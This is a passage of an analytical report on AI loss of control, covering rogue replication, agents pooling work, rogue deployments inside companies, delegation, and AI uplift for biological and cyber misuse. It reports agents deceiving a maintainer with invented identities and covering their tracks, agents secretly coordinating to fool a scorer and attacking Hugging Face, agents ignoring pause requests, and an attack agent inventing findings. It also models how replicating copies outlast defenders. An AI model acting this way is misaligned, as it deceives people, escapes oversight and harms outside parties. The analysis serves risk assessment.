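A system that hires a contractor to set up a server still has to find the contractor, explain the job, notice bad work, pay for good work and find a replacement when the contractor quits. The contractor therefore doesn't support the system in the way an operator does. The system still supplies the planning, money and recovery, and has only exchanged some engineering for management. The argument still holds, but the choice of test changes, because a model with a short horizon on software tasks might be good at persuading and managing people, which its horizon would not measure. Uuk and colleagues list persuasion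 separately from agency among the abilities relevant to loss of control.

Deceiving people costs less than paying them, and agents have now tried it without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it, with no technical barrier as a backup.

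*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single person could also cause a loss of control, by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing, but a stronger agent told to survive and spread might succeed. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats, and expect the second to face more barriers. But the two become alike once the person who released the agent stops paying for it and can't call it back, because people have leverage over the agent only while they keep helping it. Who starts the escape still affects propensity, because a model that would never escape unprompted might do so if instructed.

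The case is harder when people willingly keep helping the system. Suppose thousands of people each run a copy of an AI system because they are fond of it or make money from it. Each person can switch off only their own copy, so the system stays in circulation much as a banned film does through file sharing. It doesn't need to earn money or know how to install itself. A participant in a 2024 online debate among AI safety researchers described a commercial version in which a company lets its agents rent servers, start new copies and adapt to increase profits. Such agents remain under somebody's legal authority, but the arrangement requires less autonomy and so could arrive earlier. Neither case is rogue replication by definition, because people maintain the systems. Either could still become a loss of control if the people who want the system stopped are not the people running it.

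### Agents that pool their work

If nobody else plans and recovers from failures, the system has to. But the system could be several agents working together, while METR measures time horizons by testing agents that work alone. A group of agents could complete a project that none of them could finish alone.

In July 2026 that happened by accident. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, each meant to be isolated from the others. Some agents found a way to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

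The board gave the agents memory and a division of labor that a single run lacks. Each agent had a limited budget, but its notes stayed on the board after its run ended. The agent that started the main board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, according to a summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). The second agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would teach the others something, which no lone agent had reason to do. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

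The group could also recover from setbacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first such messages to May. In early July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service and wiped the messages without yet understanding what they were. By 8 July agents had a new board. The new agents resembled the old ones and found a similar solution to similar problems, so no agent needed to survive the wipe.

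A group of agents can succeed at tasks beyond the horizon of any one of them. If a single agent completes a task 1% of the time and 700 agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%. Real attempts are far from independent, since copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. More copies of GPT-5 would not have helped with the third of tasks near its horizon that it always failed. Pooling attempts helps most when they vary, when an agent can tell that it has succeeded, and when others can build on the result. Breaking into computers fits these conditions well, but running a business under an assumed name fits them less well because one clumsy attempt can alert everyone.

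The agents also coordinated badly at times. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. METR never saw the agents achieve their main goal of fooling the scorer, and it could not tell how much the coordination had helped or distracted them. Many agents had no need to fool the scorer, because they already had an answer it would have accepted. But they had read about a stricter version of the test and spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never switched on. METR had found this kind of poor judgment in agents earlier in the year, but here it occurred on a scale that harmed other people.

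The argument holds after the incident with one revision. The planning and recovery must come from the AI side, but many agents with a shared memory can supply them together. An evaluator therefore can't rule out the pathway by showing that one agent can't do the job. The test has to cover the largest group likely to form, including groups that nobody intended.

### Why staying in operation is not one long task

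*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the task horizon as a proxy for replication ability. It infers that GPT-5 was well short of being able to replicate, because its horizon was just over two hours and replication is estimated to need a horizon of weeks. By that measure, the gap has almost closed. Benjamin Todd projects a horizon of about one working week for the strongest models of November 2026, and at the recent pace of doubling, the horizon would pass two weeks before the summer of 2027.

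But self-sustaining operation consists mostly of short jobs, such as paying a bill, restarting a crashed program or replacing a blocked account, so there is little reason to think it resembles a software project of several weeks. It is difficult because the jobs never end and some failures are fatal. If a copy of a rogue system meets one serious problem a week and has a 90% chance of surviving each, its chance of lasting a year is 0.9^52, or about 0.4%.

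Now suppose that copies can replicate, and that each copy that survives the week has a 20% chance of setting up one new copy. The expected number of copies then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 each week, so one copy becomes about 55 in a year, on average. But outcomes vary widely. By the standard mathematics of branching processes, the chance that a single copy's whole line eventually dies out is 5/9, or 56%. For ten copies that start together and fail independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is (5/9)^10, or about 0.3%.

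A population of unreliable copies can therefore persist if the copies multiply faster than they fail. But if defenders could raise weekly losses from 1 in 10 to more than 1 in 6, the population would shrink and eventually disappear, without anyone having to find every copy at once. In practice, many copies can also fail together, because a hosting company that learns to recognize one copy can close the accounts of all of them. The system would then need to adapt, which requires general autonomy.

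None of the three numbers in this example (the rate of loss, the rate of copying and how strongly failures are correlated) can be worked out from a task horizon. Tests labelled self-replication often don't measure them either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, defines self-replication as deploying a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. This definition covers copying and installing but doesn't require the agent to earn income. In one of the paper's test scenarios, the agent has to cope with an automatic process that periodically shuts down running services to reclaim resources, but not with paying rent or with a person who has noticed it.

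A short horizon is also weaker evidence of safety than the argument suggests, because a narrow system can persist on a few well-practiced skills. To rule out rogue replication, evaluators would have to show directly that a system cannot sustain its own operation, and this is the indicator they have measured least.

### A low bar, and what it rules out

In the 2024 debate, researchers disagreed over whether replication deserves this much attention. One called it an uncompelling threat, arguing that a rogue system of roughly human ability would operate at the fringes of society, always fighting off attempts to find it. To stay relevant, it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far fewer chips. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AI systems sensitive work, including AI research, and some of those systems might be misaligned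 too. The critic also recalled that replication had entered the field mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly tracked other dangers and was more concrete to measure, and that people later mistook it for the danger itself.

A defender replied that ruling out replication is a fairly natural way to rule out most direct danger from a model, since a model that can't buy servers and keep itself running is unlikely to manage anything worse. The critic agreed, but only because replication takes so little skill. Most people could buy computing power, whereas the plausible routes to catastrophe involve hacking at an expert or superhuman level. The defender thought replication took somewhat more skill, about that of a decent software engineer.

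They disagreed less than they seemed to. Because the bar is low, failure to clear it is very reassuring, but success is uninformative, since a model that clears it might be anywhere between a competent freelancer and something that could defeat a national cybersecurity agency. The bar was useful in 2024, when models failed many of the easy tasks. Now that models can carry out days of software work, it has almost stopped being useful, and the critic's point matters more.

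The two did disagree about what a population of rogue AIs would do to the world. The defender worried mainly that rogue AIs would undermine government attempts to slow AI development once it had become dangerous. Governments can find companies through their offices and employees, but rogue systems have neither, and they might overtake developers who had agreed to stop. The defender guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. The critic answered that a world able to coordinate on a slowdown could also restrict the supply of chips to rogue agents, and that larger rogue operations would be easier to detect. A third participant doubted that, because many chips are untracked and governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks that work in small cells. Nobody had data that could settle the disagreement, and there is still little.

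The third participant also suggested how a developer could use a failed test. If a model clearly could not carry out the security operation needed to avoid being shut down, that would be a fairly strong argument that it poses no threat as a rogue agent. The defender accepted this but added that the same model might cause serious trouble through the access its developer had given it, since companies may grant their internal agents wide powers with few controls. The third participant agreed and limited the claim to agents operating independently.

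### Rogue agents inside a company

That concession has turned out to be important because an agent inside an AI company already has chips, electricity and often its own weights close by, all at the company's expense. It doesn't need to earn money as long as nobody notices what it is doing. METR calls the relevant danger a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. Early in 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information on how the companies used them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

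OpenAI's July incident came about four months later. It was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. But the agents' joint project ran for eleven days, from 8 to 19 July, before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs. During that time people did not know about the project, so they could not direct or correct it. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incident was more than a nuisance but well short of great damage, which puts it near the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control. The agents were autonomous by any reasonable standard, yet they depended on OpenAI for their chips the whole time. When many runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the attack coordinators METR identified, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

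So loss of control does not require a system to sustain itself, at least while it lasts only days and somebody else is unknowingly paying, but persisting for longer does. The longer a rogue system has to continue after people notice it, the more it needs its own money and machines, and the closer it comes to the case in which autonomy is part of what loss of control is.

The incident also shows that high autonomy does not by itself determine what agents pursue or how they behave. OpenAI traced much of the agents' behavior to their refusal to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were trying to get a passing score rather than gain power. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could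 fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product, even though the abilities in its weights were unchanged.

Opportunity made a similar difference, because OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

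AISI's incident later that month provides a rough comparison between models. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge as intended. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional. The overall rate of 8% is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The results do show that models with enough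 skill to act outside their instructions can differ a lot in how often they do it.

AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI took longer to work out what was happening, but it too could end the activity by switching off its own machines. Neither organization had to search for copies that funded themselves.

### How strong the experimental evidence is

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic attempt to grade the experimental evidence on loss of control. They took eight properties that theorists regard as necessary for loss of control and found 19 studies of them. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They then labeled each property by the quality and direction of the evidence. These labels are not probabilities.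 Uuk and colleagues also repeated the grading with stricter and more lenient standards.

| Property | Strict | Main rating | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

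The rating for agency rests on three studies, two of them from METR, that document autonomous work mainly on programming and other technical tasks. Uuk and colleagues object that success in such work does not show that a model would be equally autonomous in a very different field, such as manipulating people or running a weapons project. None of the three studies tested this. Horizons have the same weakness as a measure of self-sustaining operation.

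The low rating for replication comes from a conflict between two studies. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that models could copy themselves, while RepliBench found that models could do many of the parts but not the whole. Under the review's rules, one study for and one against make a property "speculative", the same label it would get if both studies were worthless. That seems too harsh. The studies tested different abilities, and both could easily be right, since copying and installing were within reach in early 2025, while passing identity checks and lasting for long periods were not. The review itself calls them complementary. The better reason for caution is that neither study showed models sustaining replication without human help against realistic obstacles.

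The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it misses both July incidents and the steep rise, up to February 2026, in the success rates that Air and colleagues report. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous properties may never be tested in realistic experiments, because no responsible laboratory would run them. The July incidents accidentally provided some of that realism. They make the case for agency considerably stronger than "weakly plausible", and they add real examples of deception and of cooperation between agents. They provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system can support itself, because none of the agents had to.

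### Losing control by delegation

Uuk and colleagues say that autonomy is necessary for loss of control, but they mean loss of control to AI systems that seek power and resist correction. They deliberately leave out other routes, including one that the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment they cite, calls passive loss of control. People hand more and more important decisions to AI systems, because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. People can then no longer correct the systems in practice, even if no system has gone rogue.

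Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day at a bank. An employee who spends ten minutes on each file can check 48 in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than 5% of the applications. After a few years, the bank has let its loan officers go, the system's reasons refer to patterns that no employee understands, and competition from rivals with similar systems has made it impossible to go back to slower methods. The bank could still shut the system down, but it would then have to stop lending, so it keeps the system running even when it suspects that something is wrong. One bank in this position is a business problem, but if most of an economy's banks, grid operators and ministries were in the same position, the result would fit the definition of loss of control quite well.

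Self-sustaining operation plays no part in this story, because people willingly pay for the computing power. General autonomy contributes, because people delegate more to a more capable agent, but the loan system could be a program that only produces a score, as long as employees always follow it. Longer task horizons also contribute, because a manager can check an assistant's work every few minutes, but 50,000 lines of code that an agent returns after a week are much harder to review properly. Still, failing an autonomy test rules out very little of this risk, because an organization can come to depend on a system that could never have run for a day by itself.

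The useful warning signs are in the organization using the system. Evaluators could measure how many decisions a person actually examines and how often that person overrules the system. If the rate of overruling falls, the system may have improved, or the reviewers may be checking less carefully. Evaluators could distinguish the two by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by asking the bank to make loans for a week with the system switched off.

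## Why people who misuse AI can do without its autonomy

A rogue AI system would have to plan, fund itself and recover from setbacks without human help. A person who misuses an AI system already does most of this. They have chosen a target, they have money, they can carry out physical tasks, and they can restart the AI if it stops before finishing. The AI only has to supply what the person lacks, so it could make a kind of misuse feasible while it is still far too dependent on people to operate without them.

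*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses ladders and gates to describe how AI can help someone cause harm. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Few actors start at the bottom. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and the remaining gap is the actor's distance to harm. A gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be.

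A model that can explain uranium enrichment barely helps an ordinary person enrich uranium, because they would still have no centrifuges. The same explanation might be useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry. A test score therefore doesn't show how dangerous a model is unless we also know who would use it.

### Adding up the effort

The simplest way to put numbers on the argument is to treat everything a plot needs as one unit of sustained effort. The person supplies *h* of it and the AI supplies *a*. Then

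misuse is feasible if h + a ≥ 1

rogue replication is feasible if a ≥ 1

If the person supplies 0.8, the AI needs to supply only 0.2, a fifth of what it would need on its own. If a well-staffed team supplies 0.95, the AI needs to supply only 0.05. As AI systems improve, misuse by capable people becomes feasible first, then misuse by less capable people, and finally rogue replication. The model assumes that a plot and a replication attempt are equally large, which is almost certainly false, but misuse still comes first unless replication is much easier.

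The sum also treats all effort as interchangeable, which is more misleading. Suppose a plot has three ingredients of equal weight: persistence, hands and expertise. Someone with all the persistence and hands it needs but only 40% of the expertise also has an *h* of 0.8. The AI has to supply the other 60% of the expertise, so an agent that can work all week but knows no more than its user adds nothing. A better condition is that the person's share and the AI's share add up to 1 for each ingredient separately. Under that condition, a chatbot with no autonomy could close the whole gap if it knew enough and could convey that knowledge.

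The argument is also weaker for people who were not already close to being able to do harm. A lone novice might have an *h* of only 0.2, in which case the AI has to supply 0.8, and the difference from rogue replication is small. The argument is therefore weakest for the large number of people whom AI might enable to do harm for the first time.

A person can make up for an AI's lack of autonomy by retrying when it fails, but only if they know enough to notice its mistakes. For example, a person with a 40-hour project and an AI with a task horizon of 80 minutes can divide the project into 30 pieces of 80 minutes each. The AI will succeed in about half its attempts. If the person can recognize a bad result and try again, the 30 pieces take about 60 attempts, which is tedious but possible. (In practice, the AI would fail at some pieces every time, and the person would have to do those or divide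 them further.) If the person can't tell good results from bad ones, all 30 pieces have to come out right the first time, and the chance of that is about one in a billion.

### The protections of May 2025

Biological misuse is the best test of this argument because it requires expertise and physical work as well as effort, and because researchers have measured how well people do on relevant tasks with and without AI.

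Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic protected with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these safeguards are meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft. The filters that block dangerous answers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic presented using the safeguards as a precaution because it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required them.

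Part of the evidence was a planning trial that Anthropic describes in its test report on the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but doesn't say it was randomized. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group, 42% to a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Claude Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

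The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was acceptable, but Anthropic acted because it was too close to the 2.8 limit. The trial could not have reached the upper threshold, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists Anthropic as the only one that had reported a trial with human participants.

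Anthropic tested the model's autonomy at the same time:

| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Result | Anthropic's line for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | 2.53 times the control score | Over 2.8 uncertain, 5 or more significant |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | 0.83 and 0.72 | Over 0.5 uncertain, over 0.8 concerning |
| Hard software problems | 16.6 of 42 solved | More than half |
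| One difficult programming task | 33% of attempts succeeded | 20% |
| AI research tasks | 0.355 | 0.6 |

Opus 4 crossed one of the three thresholds for autonomy, on a programming task that Anthropic then retired as too easy. It fell well short of the other two, and every Anthropic researcher in an internal survey agreed that it could not do the job of an entry-level colleague. Anthropic concluded that the model did not pose the autonomy risks it was looking for. *tdko's shortform* reports METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon as 80 minutes. Replication would take 60 times as long, or two 40-hour weeks, at the low end of what *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests.

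So Anthropic introduced protections against biological misuse when its model could not reliably do a morning's programming, as the argument predicts. This is only moderate evidence, because it depends on when a cautious company became worried about misuse, and the company could have been wrong. Autonomy also mattered to the decision, because Anthropic's concern rose partly as a result of the virology tasks in the table, which an agent carried out by itself using tools. These tasks required some autonomy within a narrow field, though far less than a system would need to look after itself.

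A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such evaluations show much about what an amateur could do. An experiment to test this, with Opus 4 among its models, began before the end of June.

### From plans to laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of its kind so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked in a real laboratory, without teaching, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The AI group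 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Those judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Across all participants, the groups didn't differ significantly on any single task. The closest to a significant difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% and 63% succeeded. That difference is significant by the usual standard, but one such result isn't very surprising given several tasks and two ways of counting participants. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task of this sort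 about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Hardly anyone did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make a very large effect unlikely. One of the organizers, writing for METR (2026), reports that it surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The organizer adds that participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well, so the trial could understate what more practiced users would achieve. Two in five people in the AI group never showed the AI a picture of their work.

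The results look very different for planning and computer-based tasks. CSIS cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to work on at a computer for up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, did longer tasks either with AI or without it. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

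They also found an exception. On a long virology design problem, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which is no real difference. Both groups had received the main research paper on the subject, so the AI had less to add. This null result is hard to interpret because the researchers left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

The novices often did worse with AI than the AI did alone. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, experts without AI 33%, and the best model alone 49%. In the simple sum, *h* + *a* was smaller than *a*. A person who overrules a correct answer, or never asks the right question, loses some of the help the AI could have given. This counts against the assumption that AI simply supplies whatever a person lacks.

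It also helps explain why better plans did not lead to more finished work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, which describes a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff, reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI improves an inexperienced person's practical skills enough for them to do the work competently. A written plan is at most a step towards that. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

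The laboratory trial was also a fairly clean, though unintended, test of what the participants were missing. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, paid the participants, and let them attempt each task as often as they liked. The participants therefore had plenty of persistence and could do the physical work themselves, but they lacked expertise, and the AI chat assistants of mid-2025 did not supply enough of it. More autonomy of the kind that keeps a system running for weeks would have made little difference, since the participants were already there five days a week. But on the DNA assembly task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and participants couldn't tell. An agent that checked its recommendations with specialist software before giving them might have done better.

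### Agents in place of a missing team

The main objection is that an agent could take the place of the colleagues a lone attacker doesn't have, by planning, running the analysis, finding its own mistakes and trying again. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* claims that agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves, so more people can use specialized software that once required training. It also claims that agents let experts try out many more designs than before. If so, autonomy does contribute to misuse, and contributes most where *h* is low.

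Trials that include agents support the first claim for work at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports that agents have outperformed the median expert on several digital tasks, including laboratory automation. The most direct comparison between agents and people with AI comes from Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model with the 16-hour horizon. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points at which a single mistake would make the procedure fail.

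Twelve biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, and ten using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Five agents running Mythos Preview without a biologist averaged 4.0. The samples are small, but the biologists seem to have added nothing to the protocol that the agent couldn't provide.

However, no person or agent produced a complete protocol. An agent that gets 4 of 18 points wrong is right about 78% of the time. If mistakes were independent, it would have about a 1% chance of getting all 18 points right, and it would need to be right 96% of the time on each point to have an even chance. An expert who could find and correct the four mistakes would have a working protocol by the end of the day, but a novice wouldn't know which points to doubt.

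In June 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI can replace the specialist who would find them. The test used Claude Mythos 5 on a beneficial task, planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Three were specialists in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the disease in question, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had outscored all three specialist teams. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

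Anthropic ran the exercise again with Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialist teams did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. With so few teams, the two results are compatible, and both suggest that a competent biologist with a good model can now do without a specialist for much of the planning. The specialists' one remaining advantage was that they noticed technical problems the model had not raised. More generally, users tended to catch the model's errors if they knew how to challenge it, but otherwise carried them forward.

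These exercises tested people and models working together, so they are better evidence about expertise than about autonomy. The evidence on recovering from mistakes, which is part of general autonomy, is less favorable to the objection. In another trial of Mythos 5, five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user, tried to plan a catastrophic attack. Every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model recovered poorly when they pointed out its errors, and that it sometimes noticed a scientific flaw in a request and went ahead anyway. Anthropic still thinks the model could materially improve the chances of a well-resourced team of experts, and the people on such a team can correct the model's mistakes themselves.

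Agents seem to be better at troubleshooting when they can run experiments and see the results. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) puts them in simulations of real laboratories where something has gone wrong. In the successful runs that were compared with an expert's solution, 36% of the experiments agents requested were not in that solution. Most of these were extra checks that the agents had devised. Three agents independently came up with the same small pilot experiment to find out whether the problem was in the sample or an ingredient was missing. This is much closer to what a missing colleague would do than anything in the planning trials. But a simulation carries out each instruction perfectly, which the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory could not do.

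Some laboratories already use agents in most of the roles. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics experiment in which different models acted as principal investigator, computational researcher, experimentalist and manager. People assembled the apparatus, told the agents what it could do, and set limits on voltage and power. An agent can therefore do much of a research team's work once somebody has built a setup that a computer can operate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of such systems, warns against conflating three jobs: proposing an experiment, carrying it out, and confirming that the result is real. Several of the best-known research agents do only the first. ChemAgents is one that goes further. It physically completed six multistep chemistry tasks and then a seventh in a different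 laboratory, but people had prescribed all seven.

Task horizons measured on software transfer least to physical work. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's real-world horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, and found that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer models can probably do better at making coffee, but an agent with a horizon of several days in programming may still be a poor substitute for a laboratory technician.

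The objection is therefore partly right. Autonomy gives a lone person some of the help a team would provide, particularly in analysis and design, and it contributes more as the person does less. But misuse doesn't require autonomy, because people who have colleagues can get the same help from them and use the AI for advice. A novice's largest remaining gaps are physical skill and the judgment to see when something has gone wrong. Today's agents supply little of that skill and an uncertain amount of that judgment.

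The trials leave two important cases untested. None of them put experts in a physical laboratory with AI, although experts need less help to cause harm. METR's post on the laboratory trial calls for pilot studies of expert teams, but warns that these teams will be harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define. The trials also did not give novices at a laboratory bench an agent instead of a chat assistant. A trial that gave one group the internet, another a chat assistant and a third an agent built on the same model would directly measure how much autonomy adds to misuse when the model's knowledge is held constant.

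## Misuse in which AI agents do most of the work

Biology fits the view that misuse doesn't need autonomy, because so much of the work is manual. Breaking into computers fits it less well, because an agent can do nearly all of the work without a body, and since 2025 agents have done most of it in real attacks. People have also described two kinds of misuse that seem impossible without autonomy: deliberately releasing an agent that supports itself, and seizing power with AI workers in place of human accomplices.

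### One attack or two thousand

Whether an attack is feasible is a separate question from how many attacks one person can run. Skilled people broke into companies long before AI could help them, but each intrusion took up their time. Suppose an operation needs *T* hours of judgement, such as reading what a probe has found and deciding what to try next. If AI does a share *f* of this, a person still has to supply *T*(1 − *f*) hours. Someone with *H* hours to give can therefore run

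N = H / (T(1 − f))

operations. With *H* at 2,000 hours, about a working year, and *T* at 100 hours, the numbers are:

| Share done by AI (f) | Human hours per operation | Operations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2,000 |

Giving the first half of the work to AI adds 20 operations a year, while raising AI's share from 98% to 99% adds 1,000. Autonomy therefore matters most as human involvement nears zero. (Amdahl's law describes the same relation in computing, where the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much faster the whole program can run.) At *f* = 1 the formula gives no number, because human attention is no longer the limit. The number of operations then depends on computing power, the supply of vulnerable targets or the speed of the defenders.

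The share *f* doesn't have to come from an agent. In early 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in under six weeks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. AI wrote the plans and the tools, and the tools looked for devices with weak passwords, which takes no planning. When a target was better protected, the attacker usually failed and moved on to an easier one. Ordinary scripts are enough to repeat the same attack, so autonomy becomes useful when every target is different and somebody has to work out what to do next.

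Scale can also determine whether an attack is feasible. Suppose someone wants to hit 200 hospitals in the week before defenders share a fix, and each attack takes 100 hours of work. Rearranging the formula shows that the AI's share, *f*, must be at least 1 − *H*/(*TN*). A lone attacker with a 40-hour week needs *f* = 0.998, so the AI must be almost completely autonomous. A team of 100 needs only 0.8. An intelligence service with 500 people to spare needs no AI, though AI would be convenient. Autonomy therefore has a large effect on how many actors could carry out such an attack, but it is not part of the threat itself, because the hospitals would be no better off with 500 human attackers.

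### What agents did in real attacks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the coding agent Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen logins, and decided which data to take and keep. The group succeeded against a handful of its targets.

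Anthropic also gives working times for two stages of the campaign. Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes in one stage, and for 2 to 6 hours and 5 to 20 minutes in the other. People therefore supplied about 4% of the working time, which would multiply the number of operations by 25. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work would multiply it by only 5 to 10. The formula should use the share of human judgement that the agents replaced, which neither figure quite measures, and the working times also leave out the work of building the system. So even for the best-documented campaign, the multiplier is uncertain by a factor of five.

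The operators also had to spend time checking Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work. If every operation needs one hour of human checking, a person with 2,000 hours can run at most 2,000 operations, however well the agents do everything else.

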